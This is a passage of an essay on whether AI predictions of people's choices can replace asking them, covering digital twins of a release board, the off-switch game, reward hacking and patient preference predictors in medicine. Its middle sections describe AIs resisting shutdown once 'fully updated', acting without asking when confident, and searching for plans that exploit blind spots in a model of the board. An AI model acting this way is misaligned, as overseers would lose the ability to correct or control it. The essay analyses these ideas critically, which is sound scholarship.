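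Keswani and colleagues ask which preference an AI should follow when someone's preferences change. Ana's twin should probably ignore a change in her answers if she was tired, but it should adopt the change if she had learned something. Her choices alone may not show which happened. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), 4 of 20 participants changed their opinions while discussing kidney cases with the researchers. A model trained only on their first answers would have missed this, and one trained only on their last answers would have no record of why they changed.

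Drift also makes old consultations less useful. Five months of checks can exclude a 1% error rate only if the model and the board have stayed much the same throughout. If the members' views change so quickly that only the last 30 days are informative, the auditors have about 60 consultations, and a clean record excludes only error rates above about 5%. With *m* consultations a day and *W* days of useful history, a clean record excludes only error rates above roughly 3/(*mW*), however long the system has been running.

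A sudden change can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Suppose a new member joins the board and the model's error rate rises from 2% to 10%. Over the next month, the auditors would find about six disagreements on average instead of one, which should be enough to make them suspicious. By then, the agent would have made about 480,000 additional wrong decisions. The company shouldn't wait for the audit to detect changes it already knows about, such as a new director or a new kind of product. It could start consulting the board more often as soon as they happen.

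The model can change too. Park and colleagues caution that their simulations rely on a closed commercial model whose behaviour may differ between versions. If the company replaces the model that runs Ana's twin, or retrains the twin on her latest answers, the twin's old record is that of a different system. The update may well make the twin more accurate, but the auditors need new evidence to be confident of that.

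## What asking a living person adds when the prediction is good

An audit can estimate how often a twin's answers differ from Ana's, but the company also needs to know how much those differences matter and whether interrupting Ana is worthwhile. The *off-switch game*, a simple model from AI safety research, offers a way to calculate this. It also helps explain why an AI that predicts people well might stop asking them.

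### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has one action in mind. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for her, but it doesn't know the action's value to her, *U*. Switching off has a value of zero.

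A rational human who knows *U* permits the action unless *U* is negative. The advantage of asking over the robot's best choice without asking is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\ \ge\ 0$$

Asking is never worse than not asking, because the human blocks the bad actions and permits the good ones. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot has any uncertainty about whether *U* is positive or negative, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

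*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, who co-developed the game. An AI assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it avoids the bookings she would refuse, which have a 40% chance of occurring and an average loss of 20.

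Rob has a reason to wait for Alice only because her answer depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If she approved or refused at random, Rob would have no reason to wait. The game therefore gives an AI a reason to consult someone who knows the answer, but not a reason to consult a person simply because they are a person.

### Replacing Alice with a predictor

Suppose Rob has a model that correctly predicts whether the booking would be good or bad for Alice with probability *q*, and that its errors are equally likely whether the stakes are large or small. If Rob follows the model, it keeps a fraction *q* of the 18 from good bookings and suffers a fraction 1 − *q* of the 8 from bad ones:

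$$18q-8(1-q)=26q-8$$

| Accuracy of the model (*q*) | Value of following it | Extra value of asking an Alice who is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 13 |
| about 0.69 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 15.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 17.74 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 18 | 0 |

Using a model that is right less than 69% of the time is worse than booking without any prediction. At 90% accuracy, the model provides about two thirds of the benefit of asking the person, and at 100%, asking adds nothing.

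Alice can be wrong too. If she is right with probability *h*, and her errors are also unrelated to the stakes, asking her and doing as she says is worth 26*h* − 8. If Rob has to follow either Alice or the model, asking Alice gives better expected outcomes only if *h* is greater than *q*. This comparison expresses in numbers the view that the better judgement should decide. It leaves out sovereignty, because it gives no value to Alice's having the last say about her own hotel.

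Following a model that copies Alice's answers, mistakes included, is worth exactly as much as asking her. To do better, Rob needs to predict what is good for Alice even where she would get it wrong, which means delegating to AI judgement. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes earlier work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which found that when people aren't perfectly rational, an AI that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that obeys.

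The size of the errors also matters. A 90% accurate model would yield 17.75 if it were wrong only about hotels worth between −5 and 5, but 12.5 if it were wrong only about hotels worth more than 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a fallible human errs mostly when little is at stake. If Alice were wrong only about hotels worth between −10 and 10, she would be 80% accurate, but asking her would yield 17, more than the 15.4 from a 90% accurate model whose errors are unrelated to the stakes. Nobody has shown that directors err in this way, but a company that compares a director's accuracy with her twin's should also compare how bad their mistakes are.

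Rob could also use Alice's answer as evidence without being bound by it. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and Alice 85%, with independent errors. Following Alice alone yields 14.1. The best policy is to book if either answer is yes, which yields 15.85, slightly more than following the model alone. So a less accurate person can still be worth asking. But under this policy, Alice can secure a booking when the model's answer is no, and she can never stop one when its answer is yes. A release board in the same position would improve the company's results but have no veto.

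### An AI that has learned enough

Neth uses the same distinction between deferring to someone and learning from her. In his version of the example, the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40, while asking and following her answer is worth 40.5 if the answer always reflects her preferences. But Rob might mishear her, or she might be deceiving herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2%, Rob expects a better result from booking without asking than from following her answer. At 2%, Rob would be willing to hear her answer but would book the hotel whatever she said.

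That looks reasonable if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. Neth objects that the game was supposed to protect people when designers specified human preferences incorrectly. If the AI defers only when it starts with the right beliefs about those preferences, the designers have to specify those beliefs correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard. In his example, Rob considers a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. Rob is confident that people would want this and has some doubt that their answers would reveal their real preferences, so Rob goes ahead without asking.

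Neth also questions whether an AI would always want to learn. An agent whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome may avoid information because it could be misleading. An agent that isn't sure it will revise its beliefs correctly may avoid information for a similar reason.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises an objection that applies even if people's answers are perfectly reliable. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is right and that humans know which. It starts to pursue the first goal and sees its programmers reaching for the off switch, so it concludes that the first is wrong. It could then guess between the other two or pursue a mixture of them. Letting the programmers switch it off may be better than either option, because they will then pursue the right goal, even if less efficiently than the AI would.

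But the AI could instead avoid being switched off, learn from people which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it is "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their model: if the robot could learn about the human's preferences in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

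Making the AI permanently uncertain doesn't solve the problem. If it believes that human behaviour reveals nothing about the right goal, it also has no reason to think that people would pursue that goal better than it would. Once it expects no more useful evidence, it will act on an average of the goals it still considers possible, much as if it were sure of its goal.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Russell answered that the AI will ask whenever it has any doubt about the human's decision, and that if it has none, it is indifferent between asking and acting. Avoiding shutdown to keep observing is also an action, so the AI should ask first unless it is sure that this is harmless. He thought Yudkowsky's objection assumed an AI that had ruled out people's real goals from the start. He also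 said that if the AI's goal were slightly wrong but gave people 99.9% of what they wanted, they would probably still do far better than they would on their own.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when more evidence no longer seems worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected that any learning rule we can currently state would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people could trust to act alone, but even that AI wouldn't let them switch it off. The post's author concluded that they mainly disagreed about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct.

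Some people who favour Russell's approach accept that a fully informed AI wouldn't always let people switch it off. They don't consider this a defect, since good parents don't do whatever an angry toddler demands. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. An AI with a very long future could also study people's wishes for centuries before it did anything drastic. This is a good defence if the AI's assumptions about people are correct. But if it misinterprets how behaviour reveals preferences, centuries of study may only make it more confident in the wrong answer, and by then people can't stop it.

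The toddler comparison also assumes that someone knows which party is less reliable. In the hotel example, Rob uses its own estimate of *q* to decide whether to ask Alice. Suppose Rob estimates its accuracy at 99% when it is really 80%, and correctly believes that Alice is right 90% of the time. Rob would calculate that asking her loses 2.34, when it would actually gain 2.6. The estimate of *q* should therefore come from people who compare the predictions with real answers, not from the system that would stop asking if the estimate were high enough.

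Russell's point about indifference, which implies that an AI has no reason to resist being required to ask, holds only if asking carries no penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds one penalty for the AI's question and another for the human's review, so asking is worthwhile only when the expected benefit of correction exceeds both combined. If consulting an Alice who is always right carried a penalty of just 1 unit in Russell's example, Rob would stop asking once its model was about 96% accurate. A company that wants consultations to continue after that needs another reason to require them, such as checking the model or respecting the board's authority.

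### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Alice knows everything that matters in the original game, but a release board doesn't. The AI may know more about the test results, while the members may know more about the hospitals that will use the product. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study this kind of situation with an assistant that writes code to delete files. The code suits either an old or a new version of the user's operating system. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has written, and only the user knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely:

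| User's system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to approve when she has the new version and refuse when she has the old one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new-style code, which could crash the computer, and runs old-style code without asking, since the worst result there is a loss of 1. The assistant therefore serves the user best by sometimes not consulting her, even though both are rational and want the same thing.

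Giving the human more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user knows only roughly which version she has. When she knows exactly, the best policy is to ask about only one kind of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33 even though she makes fewer of the decisions. A company that judged its oversight by how often the AI consulted the board could therefore be misled.

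The more important result for a digital twin is that if one side has all the relevant information the other has, that side can decide alone without any loss. A twin that Ana's engineers built in March lacks what a hospital director told Ana yesterday. Asking her brings in that information, however well the twin predicts her from the facts it has. But she could instead give the twin that information, and then asking her might no longer be necessary.

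If the assistant could tell the user exactly what code it had written, she could make every decision, just as it could if she told it her version. The average payoff would be 2 either way. When both can share everything, the payoffs give no reason to prefer one as the decision-maker, so the choice has to depend on something else, such as who has the authority. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs may not capture everything people care about. An AI that avoids shutdown to maximise an incomplete score may be doing harm that the score doesn't measure.

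### Searching for a plan that the model will approve

In all these games, the AI starts with a particular proposed action. A capable AI can also generate many plans and use a model of the board to choose among them, which makes a given level of accuracy in that model much less reassuring.

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 plans, and only 10 are good enough for the board to approve after careful study. A model predicts the board's verdict with 99% accuracy, for good and bad plans alike. On average, it passes 9.9 of the 10 good plans and 1% of the 990 bad ones, which is another 9.9. So about half of the plans it passes are bad.

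Consulting the real board takes relatively little work once the model has narrowed 1,000 plans to about 20. The board would approve about half of these and reject the others, which the model had passed by mistake. A company could let the model reject plans on its own but require a real vote before carrying one out, though it would occasionally lose a good plan.

So far the AI has written its plans without regard to the model's flaws. If it searches for the plan with the highest predicted approval, it will tend to find those flaws, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw and scores higher than any good plan. If the AI compares 10 plans, there is a 1% chance that at least one does this. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%, so the AI will almost certainly choose a bad plan. An audit of typical plans would rarely reveal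 the problem, because the model is still as accurate on those as it was before.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Searching through more plans for the highest score keeps helping if exceptionally good plans are more common than extreme errors in the score. As extreme errors become relatively more common, more searching becomes useless and then harmful.

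AI developers know this problem from *reward models*, which they train on people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. They use these stand-ins for human approval to train other AI systems because asking people about every answer would take too long. In the classic experiment, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold-standard" reward model so that they could check every answer against a known standard. They trained other reward models to imitate its judgements, then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the imitations. The answers' gold-standard scores rose at first, but with enough optimisation they levelled off or fell, even though the scores from the imitations kept rising.

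Newer methods haven't removed the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that it also occurs when developers train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and when a system picks the best-scoring of several answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an extreme case with a legal reasoning model. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the model's score for surface features rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a measure of what the researchers wanted stayed near zero. This case is weaker evidence about stand-ins because the score wasn't a prediction of anyone's approval.

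How much searching a model of approval can support depends on how much people have told it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit for a simplified case:

$$\text{gain in true quality}\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here *M* is the number of comparisons people have made, *K* measures how far the optimised system has moved from its original behaviour, σ is how much the possible answers vary in quality, and *p* is the share of those answers relevant to a given question. If *K* is the smaller term, more optimisation can still help. Once the term with *M* is smaller, more optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the model's errors. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. Even if every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by less than 40%.

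Aouad and colleagues tested the pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons, and their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A large reward model made the comparisons, so the fit might be worse with human judges. But a dozen rulings from a board can't support much searching, however capable the AI doing the search.

Greater capability may even increase the danger. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed, imperfect objective will tend to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe, and limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. Consulting living people helps in part because they can change the objective when they see a plan that satisfies their stated wishes in a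 terrible way.

However, a living board is also vulnerable to this kind of search. An AI could use a predicted board to find the members' blind spots, then show the members only the plan that best exploits them. A real vote would then add little protection, and even less if the model of the board were more accurate. The company would also need to limit the search, for instance by keeping that model away from the system that writes the plans. The members could ask to see some of the rejected plans and to be told how many the AI had tried.

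### Whether there is an answer to predict

The off-switch game assumes that the hotel has a definite value to Alice before Rob asks, and that she knows this value. People's wishes are often less definite. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* points out that people are sometimes wrong about what they want and sometimes don't know what they want.

Suppose Ana opens the file on the first AI system that can change patients' treatment, with no settled view about how much risk is acceptable. She compares the system with new drugs, listens to Eva's objections, and decides that what matters most is whether doctors can reverse a change in time. She then votes to refuse the release. She formed this verdict while deliberating, so there was none for a model to detect when she opened the file. If this is right, asking her does more than collect information she already had.

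One could reply that a view can be predicted before it forms, just as forecasters can predict tomorrow's rain. A good enough model could work through the file and the discussion as Ana would, and reach the view she would reach on Thursday. This reply refutes the claim that an unformed view is unpredictable in principle. It is strongest when a real meeting might take place, as in Christiano's random consultations, because the prediction is then about a definite event.

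It is less convincing when no meeting will ever happen. As with Charlie's predicted committee, the conclusion may depend on who speaks first. Suppose Ana would approve the release in 60% of the ways the meeting could plausibly go. Even a perfect model could predict only a 60% chance of approval, and a stand-in that approved on that basis would be right 60% of the time. Somebody also has to choose the rule that turns the percentage into a verdict. Approving whenever it is above 50% might be sensible for a patch and reckless for a medical system, and Ana hasn't made that choice. A real meeting can depend just as much on who speaks first, but it ends with a view that Ana holds and can reconsider.

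Making decisions also gives Ana experience, which she doesn't get when a model predicts her answers, however accurately. If a model replaces her for a year, it has to predict either what she would decide with that year's experience or what she would decide without it, and the two answers may differ for the next release. An audit can only ask the real Ana, who lacks the experience, so it might count the model's answer as an error even when it matches what she would have said with more practice. If the company instead trained the model to agree with the real Ana, it would gradually become a model of someone who has forgotten how to do the job.

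If asking helps people form their views, it can also be used to manipulate them. Neth notes that Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences, and that an AI might have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy. An AI seeking approval could choose the comparison with new drugs because it makes the risk look familiar. So the members need to control the meeting as well as the vote, including which witnesses they hear and when they have heard enough.

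Asking the members themselves matters much less for routine security patches. They settled their standards for those long ago, and a predicted meeting would mostly apply them. The first time they review a system that can change patients' treatment, they would still be working out the standard during the meeting, so a stand-in would have to set it for them.

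## Deciding for patients who cannot be asked

In every case so far, the company could have asked Ana, but doctors often have to treat patients who can't answer. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that when a key treatment decision is due, about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make it. Medicine has therefore had to work out in detail when a prediction may guide a decision.

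*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical dilemma. S, a married woman of 26, collapses at home when her heart stops, and the lack of oxygen severely damages her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. Her doctors ask the family whether to continue the feeding or let her die. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

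### Who decides, and by what standard

An adult with the capacity to decide may refuse treatment, even if others think she is being unwise. For patients without capacity, most doctors and ethicists accept three standards, applied in order. The first is an *advance directive*, a document in which someone who still has capacity states which treatments she would accept later, or who should decide for her. If no directive covers the situation, a *surrogate*, usually a relative or a person she appointed, decides by *substituted judgment*, which means choosing as the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about her values, or she was never able to form any, the surrogate decides according to her *best interests*, which means choosing what would benefit her most.

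If S had written "no tube feeding if I am permanently unconscious", she would have made the decision herself, in advance. If she had written only "no heroic measures", somebody else would have to decide whether a feeding tube counts as heroic, and the document would become an archived stand-in for her.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) point out in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* that most people never write a directive, and that doctors often can't access the ones that exist. Directives also differ in legal force. In Singapore, for example, doctors deciding about resuscitation must consider the patient's best interests but aren't legally required to follow her care plan or appointed proxy.

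### How often surrogates are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared people's answers to hypothetical medical scenarios with their surrogates' predictions. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

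Earp and colleagues describe surrogates' accuracy as hovering around chance. That seems too harsh for yes-or-no questions, where guessing would be wrong half the time and surrogates are wrong about a third of the time. Shalowitz and colleagues conclude that skill at prediction can't justify relying on surrogates. If S's husband is entitled to decide for her, it must be for some other reason, perhaps because she would have wanted him to or because families have a claim of their own. So medicine already gives authority to mediocre predictors.

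Deciding for a patient distresses many surrogates. HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* describes a review of 40 studies, covering 2,854 surrogates, which found that the emotional effects often last for months and sometimes for years.

### Two kinds of predictor

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) proposed a database from which a doctor could learn, for instance, that 90% of people like the patient would want a breathing tube in her situation. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the Patient Preference Predictor, or PPP. Researchers would survey many people about characteristics such as age, religion and education, and about the treatments they would want in various scenarios. A statistical model would use the answers of people who resemble a new patient to estimate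 what she would want.

According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler considered three roles for the PPP. The first is to help doctors and surrogates in their discussions. The second is to set a "weak default", which stands unless the surrogate objects. The third is to set a "strong default", which stands unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values. Only the first role is purely advisory. Under the strong default, a husband who disagreed with the prediction would have to give compelling reasons for overriding it.

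To build the *Personalised Patient Preference Predictor*, or P4, Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, propose to *fine-tune* a language model on text by or about the patient. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller body of text. The material could include the patient's medical records, emails, blog posts, questionnaire answers and recorded conversations with her doctors, and possibly her shopping and browsing history. The developers could train the model on the medical material more times than on the rest to give that material more weight.

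The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to reach the decision, such as how much she would want her family involved. In S's case, a PPP might predict that most young women like her would refuse further tube feeding, while a P4 might detect signs in her own writing that she would want it. Ideally S would have given permission for this in advance. If she hadn't, her surrogate could give it.

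### What exists in 2026

The P4 is still a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they are working on a detailed prototype but have not finished or formally tested it.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler systems, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that a hospital would probably have on file, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. The comparison with partners is more informative than the accuracy figure, because it covers the same people and the same question.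 The 70.6% would be much less impressive if about 70% of the participants wanted resuscitation, since predicting "yes" for everyone would then be about as accurate.

Sim and colleagues built an agent on GPT-4o and asked 15 people to train it as their proxy. In each of five rounds, participants stated their preferences and then chose whether to accept or refuse resuscitation in a scenario such as having incurable cancer with a year or two to live. They agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. The result is promising, but the test was very small. It was also easy in an important respect, because the agent had only just learned each person's preferences, which a real proxy might have to apply ten years later. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a "patient co-pilot" under development in Singapore, gives the same figure and cites the same study, so it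 isn't independent evidence.

Earp and colleagues hope that interviews about medical values could produce a predictor with "something like 85% accuracy", far above that of most surrogates. They take the 85% from Park's study of simulated survey respondents, but that figure is a normalised accuracy, so it can't be compared with surrogates' raw accuracy of 68%.

Testing a predictor on real patients is much harder. Doctors can't ask the patient, and if they withhold treatment and she dies, they can't find out whether the prediction was right. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, a press report about a project at Harborview, says the researcher can check his models only against patients who survive and can confirm the choice. Patients who survived because of treatment are probably more likely than others to say they wanted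 it, so this test could make a model that always recommends treatment look accurate.

### Whether the prediction is about the patient

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews the arguments in 16 publications. Supporters expect better predictions, less distress for families and less spending on unwanted treatment. Critics raise more arguments, including that the predictors could reproduce biases in medical data, expose private information and give doctors more power at the expense of families. The larger number of critical arguments is weak evidence about which side is right, because half of the publications were commentaries, which are often written to criticise someone else's proposal. In a survey that the review cites, 78.9% of 1,169 people said they would want a predictor to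 play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide.

One objection to the PPP is that it relies on the wrong facts. Critics argue that a decision about S's life should depend on what mattered to her, and the preferences of other married women of 26 may not have mattered to her at all. Supporters can answer that the alternative is often a relative's poor guess, or no guess if the patient has no relatives. That is a good reason to consult a PPP when nothing better is available, but it does not answer the objection.

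Earp and colleagues designed the P4 to meet this complaint. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it fails. If S's messages show what she would have wanted, people can read the messages and don't need the model. If they don't, the model relies on patterns from its general training. It then does much the same as a PPP, except that its answers imitate S's style and so appear to reflect her wishes. Even when the messages do show what she would have wanted, fine-tuning loses context, such as whether S was joking and whom she was writing to.

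Marchegiani would instead build a *Patient Preference Retriever*, an AI that searches the patient's records and messages for relevant passages. It would quote them with their dates and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The next of kin and the doctors would then weigh the passages together. This wouldn't end the dispute between S's husband and her parents, but both sides would be arguing from the same evidence.

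The dilemma leaves out indirect evidence. S may never have mentioned feeding tubes, but she may have written hundreds of messages about a disabled cousin, her faith and her fear of depending on others. Together these might settle the matter, though none would alone. Inferring a decision from such clues requires assumptions about what people with similar views generally want, as Marchegiani could object, but a close friend of S would need the same assumptions. The friend could also say which clues she had relied on, whereas it is very hard to establish which ones a fine-tuned model used. Retrieval is therefore the better starting point, and anyone who adds a prediction should have to show the passages that support it.

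### Reasons, old posts and changed minds

Starke and Jox (2024), who both later worked on the Swiss predictor, deny in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that digital twins respect a patient's autonomy. One of their reasons is that a language model can't understand why a patient held her preferences, whereas someone who shared her life might. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma even if nobody knows why. They add that a P4 could offer reasons for people to evaluate, such as a 1990 email in which the patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. The family can check that the email exists, but it is harder to check whether it influenced the model's prediction.

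Scholars also disagree about what the model should predict. Earp and colleagues now say it should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose differently. So, like Enoch, they would not let a morbid fear of needles rule out an injection. This is a sensible aim, but it makes the P4 harder to test. Researchers check predictors against the choices that healthy people say they would make, so a prediction that correctly set aside a fear of needles would count as an error.

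The data may also mislead, because many people use social media to present the version of their lives they want others to see. Someone who posts cheerfully about "fighting to the end" may be reassuring her mother. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can leave social media out, and that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss their wishes with a doctor. That is fair, but a patient who talks to her doctor about resuscitation knows she is stating her wishes about treatment, which she wasn't doing when she joked with a colleague.

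Even sincere statements go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences stayed stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. This also affects surrogates and directives, and a P4 could have the advantage of text from the patient's last weeks. But even recent text would not show how S would have reacted to her injury, because she never had a chance to write about it.

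### What a prediction does to a family

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a tool that predicts patients' preferences, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than predicted wishes. Some surrogates worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

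A predictor could relieve S's husband of the feeling that everything depends on him, but it could also make things worse. If he wants to continue feeding her and the model gives an 85% chance that she would refuse, he has to argue against a number presented as his wife's own view. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if the P4 became accurate enough, families and doctors might have a moral or even legal duty to follow its predictions, and could then no longer decide based on what they believed was best for the patient.

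Earp and colleagues answer that families could decline to consult the P4 unless the patient was known to want it, and that hospital policies should leave people responsible for the decision. They also see some value in the conflict, because it might reveal that a relative is following his own wishes or worrying about money. But declining would be awkward in a family that already disagrees. If S's parents ask for the prediction and her husband doesn't want it, he will look as if he has something to hide.

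### A signature is more than evidence

Suppose S had signed a directive refusing tube feeding, but a P4 trained on her emails gave an 80% chance that she would want it. If both were merely evidence of her wishes, her doctors could follow whichever seemed more reliable. Funer and Hempeler reject this approach, citing the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Signing the directive was an act, like making a promise. Her doctors might still ask whether she had withdrawn it or meant it for a different situation, but they shouldn't override it because of a forecast.

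If S signed nothing, even a 99% accurate prediction wouldn't be a decision she had made. Her surrogate would still have to decide, using the prediction as very good evidence. But relying on an accurate prediction wouldn't take a choice away from S, as it would from the release board, because she can no longer exercise her right to decide.

A P4 could still take the decision away from the person S would have wanted to make it. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* (2026) combined four studies and estimated that 54% of patients preferred to have their surrogates decide for them. The margin of error runs from 17% to 90%, so the estimate only suggests that many patients care who decides. If S was one of them, a P4 that overruled her husband might give her the right treatment by a method she would have hated. The P4 is supposed to predict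 such preferences too. But predicting that S would want it to have the final say wouldn't give it that authority, just as Ana's twin can't extend its own mandate by predicting that she would agree.

Funer and Hempeler conclude that developers should put at least as much effort into helping people write directives as into predicting what they would have written. An AI could explain the options, ask about a patient's values and remind her to update her answers. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors have promoted advance care planning for decades with limited success. They cite a summary of the research that found no evidence that such planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. This is a serious problem for Funer and Hempeler, who admit the record is mixed but hope better tools will improve it.

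A P4 could draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, and she could correct it and sign it. This suggestion would satisfy both sides of the debate, because she would get help with a task that most people put off and the result would be her own decision. She would have to read the draft properly, though, since her signature would mean much less if she had only skimmed twenty pages of plausible text.

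### Children who have no settled views yet

In *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) ask whether a similar tool could help with children. They adapt a British case from 2008. Hannah is 12 and has had serious illnesses since she was four. Her heart is failing, and without a transplant she will probably die within months. She understands this, refuses the transplant, asks to go home, and says she won't change her mind. The real Hannah did change her mind, and at 18 she said she was glad she had.

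Substituted judgment relies on the values a patient held when she could decide for herself. A young child has never been able to decide for herself, so the paediatric predictor would instead forecast her future preferences, such as whether she would later regret a refusal. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that such a forecast can't support substituted judgment the way predictions do for adults, but could help people judge the child's best interests.

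They think it would be most useful for children, including many adolescents, who can partly understand a decision but lack full capacity. If a young person has capacity, a forecast of regret wouldn't normally justify treating her against her will. She may be wrong about her future and still have the right to decide, although courts have sometimes overridden young people who refused treatment that would keep them alive.

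Another problem with the forecast is that the treatment helps create the person who will judge it. If Hannah has the transplant and lives, the adult Hannah will probably be glad of it, but if she refuses and dies, nobody will be left to regret or endorse the refusal. Asking only about regret therefore favours treatment. There may be excellent reasons to save a 12-year-old's life, but it would be more honest to give those reasons than to say that she has, in effect, already agreed.

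### An overseer who is only busy

Unlike S, a director in another meeting can still be asked. In Singapore, a proxy appointed under a lasting power of attorney has no power until the patient loses capacity, so the proxy can't step in just because the patient is slow to answer her phone. A surgeon still has to ask a conscious patient, even if explaining the operation takes an hour. Doctors rely on surrogates, even though they are wrong a third of the time, because the patient can't decide. That reason doesn't apply to a company that can reach Ana by Thursday.

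Slowness matters when a decision can't wait. TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* explains that doctors in an acute emergency act in the patient's best interests if they cannot establish her wishes. Similarly, if hackers are attacking hospital software tonight and no director answers, an engineer or an AI may have to install a patch within minutes. The emergency justifies installing that patch without approval, but not another one next week. It would rarely justify releasing a new product, since the board can usually still approve the release after a three-day delay.

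A company can also make its overseers unavailable by overloading them. It shouldn't be able to send five directors 200,000 files a day and then treat their silence as incapacity, just as a doctor may not sedate a patient to avoid asking for her consent. If asking about every patch is impractical, the company can hire more overseers or put the important questions to the board in advance. The directors could then set a policy or appoint stand-ins with a limited scope, much as a patient writes a directive or names a proxy while she is well.

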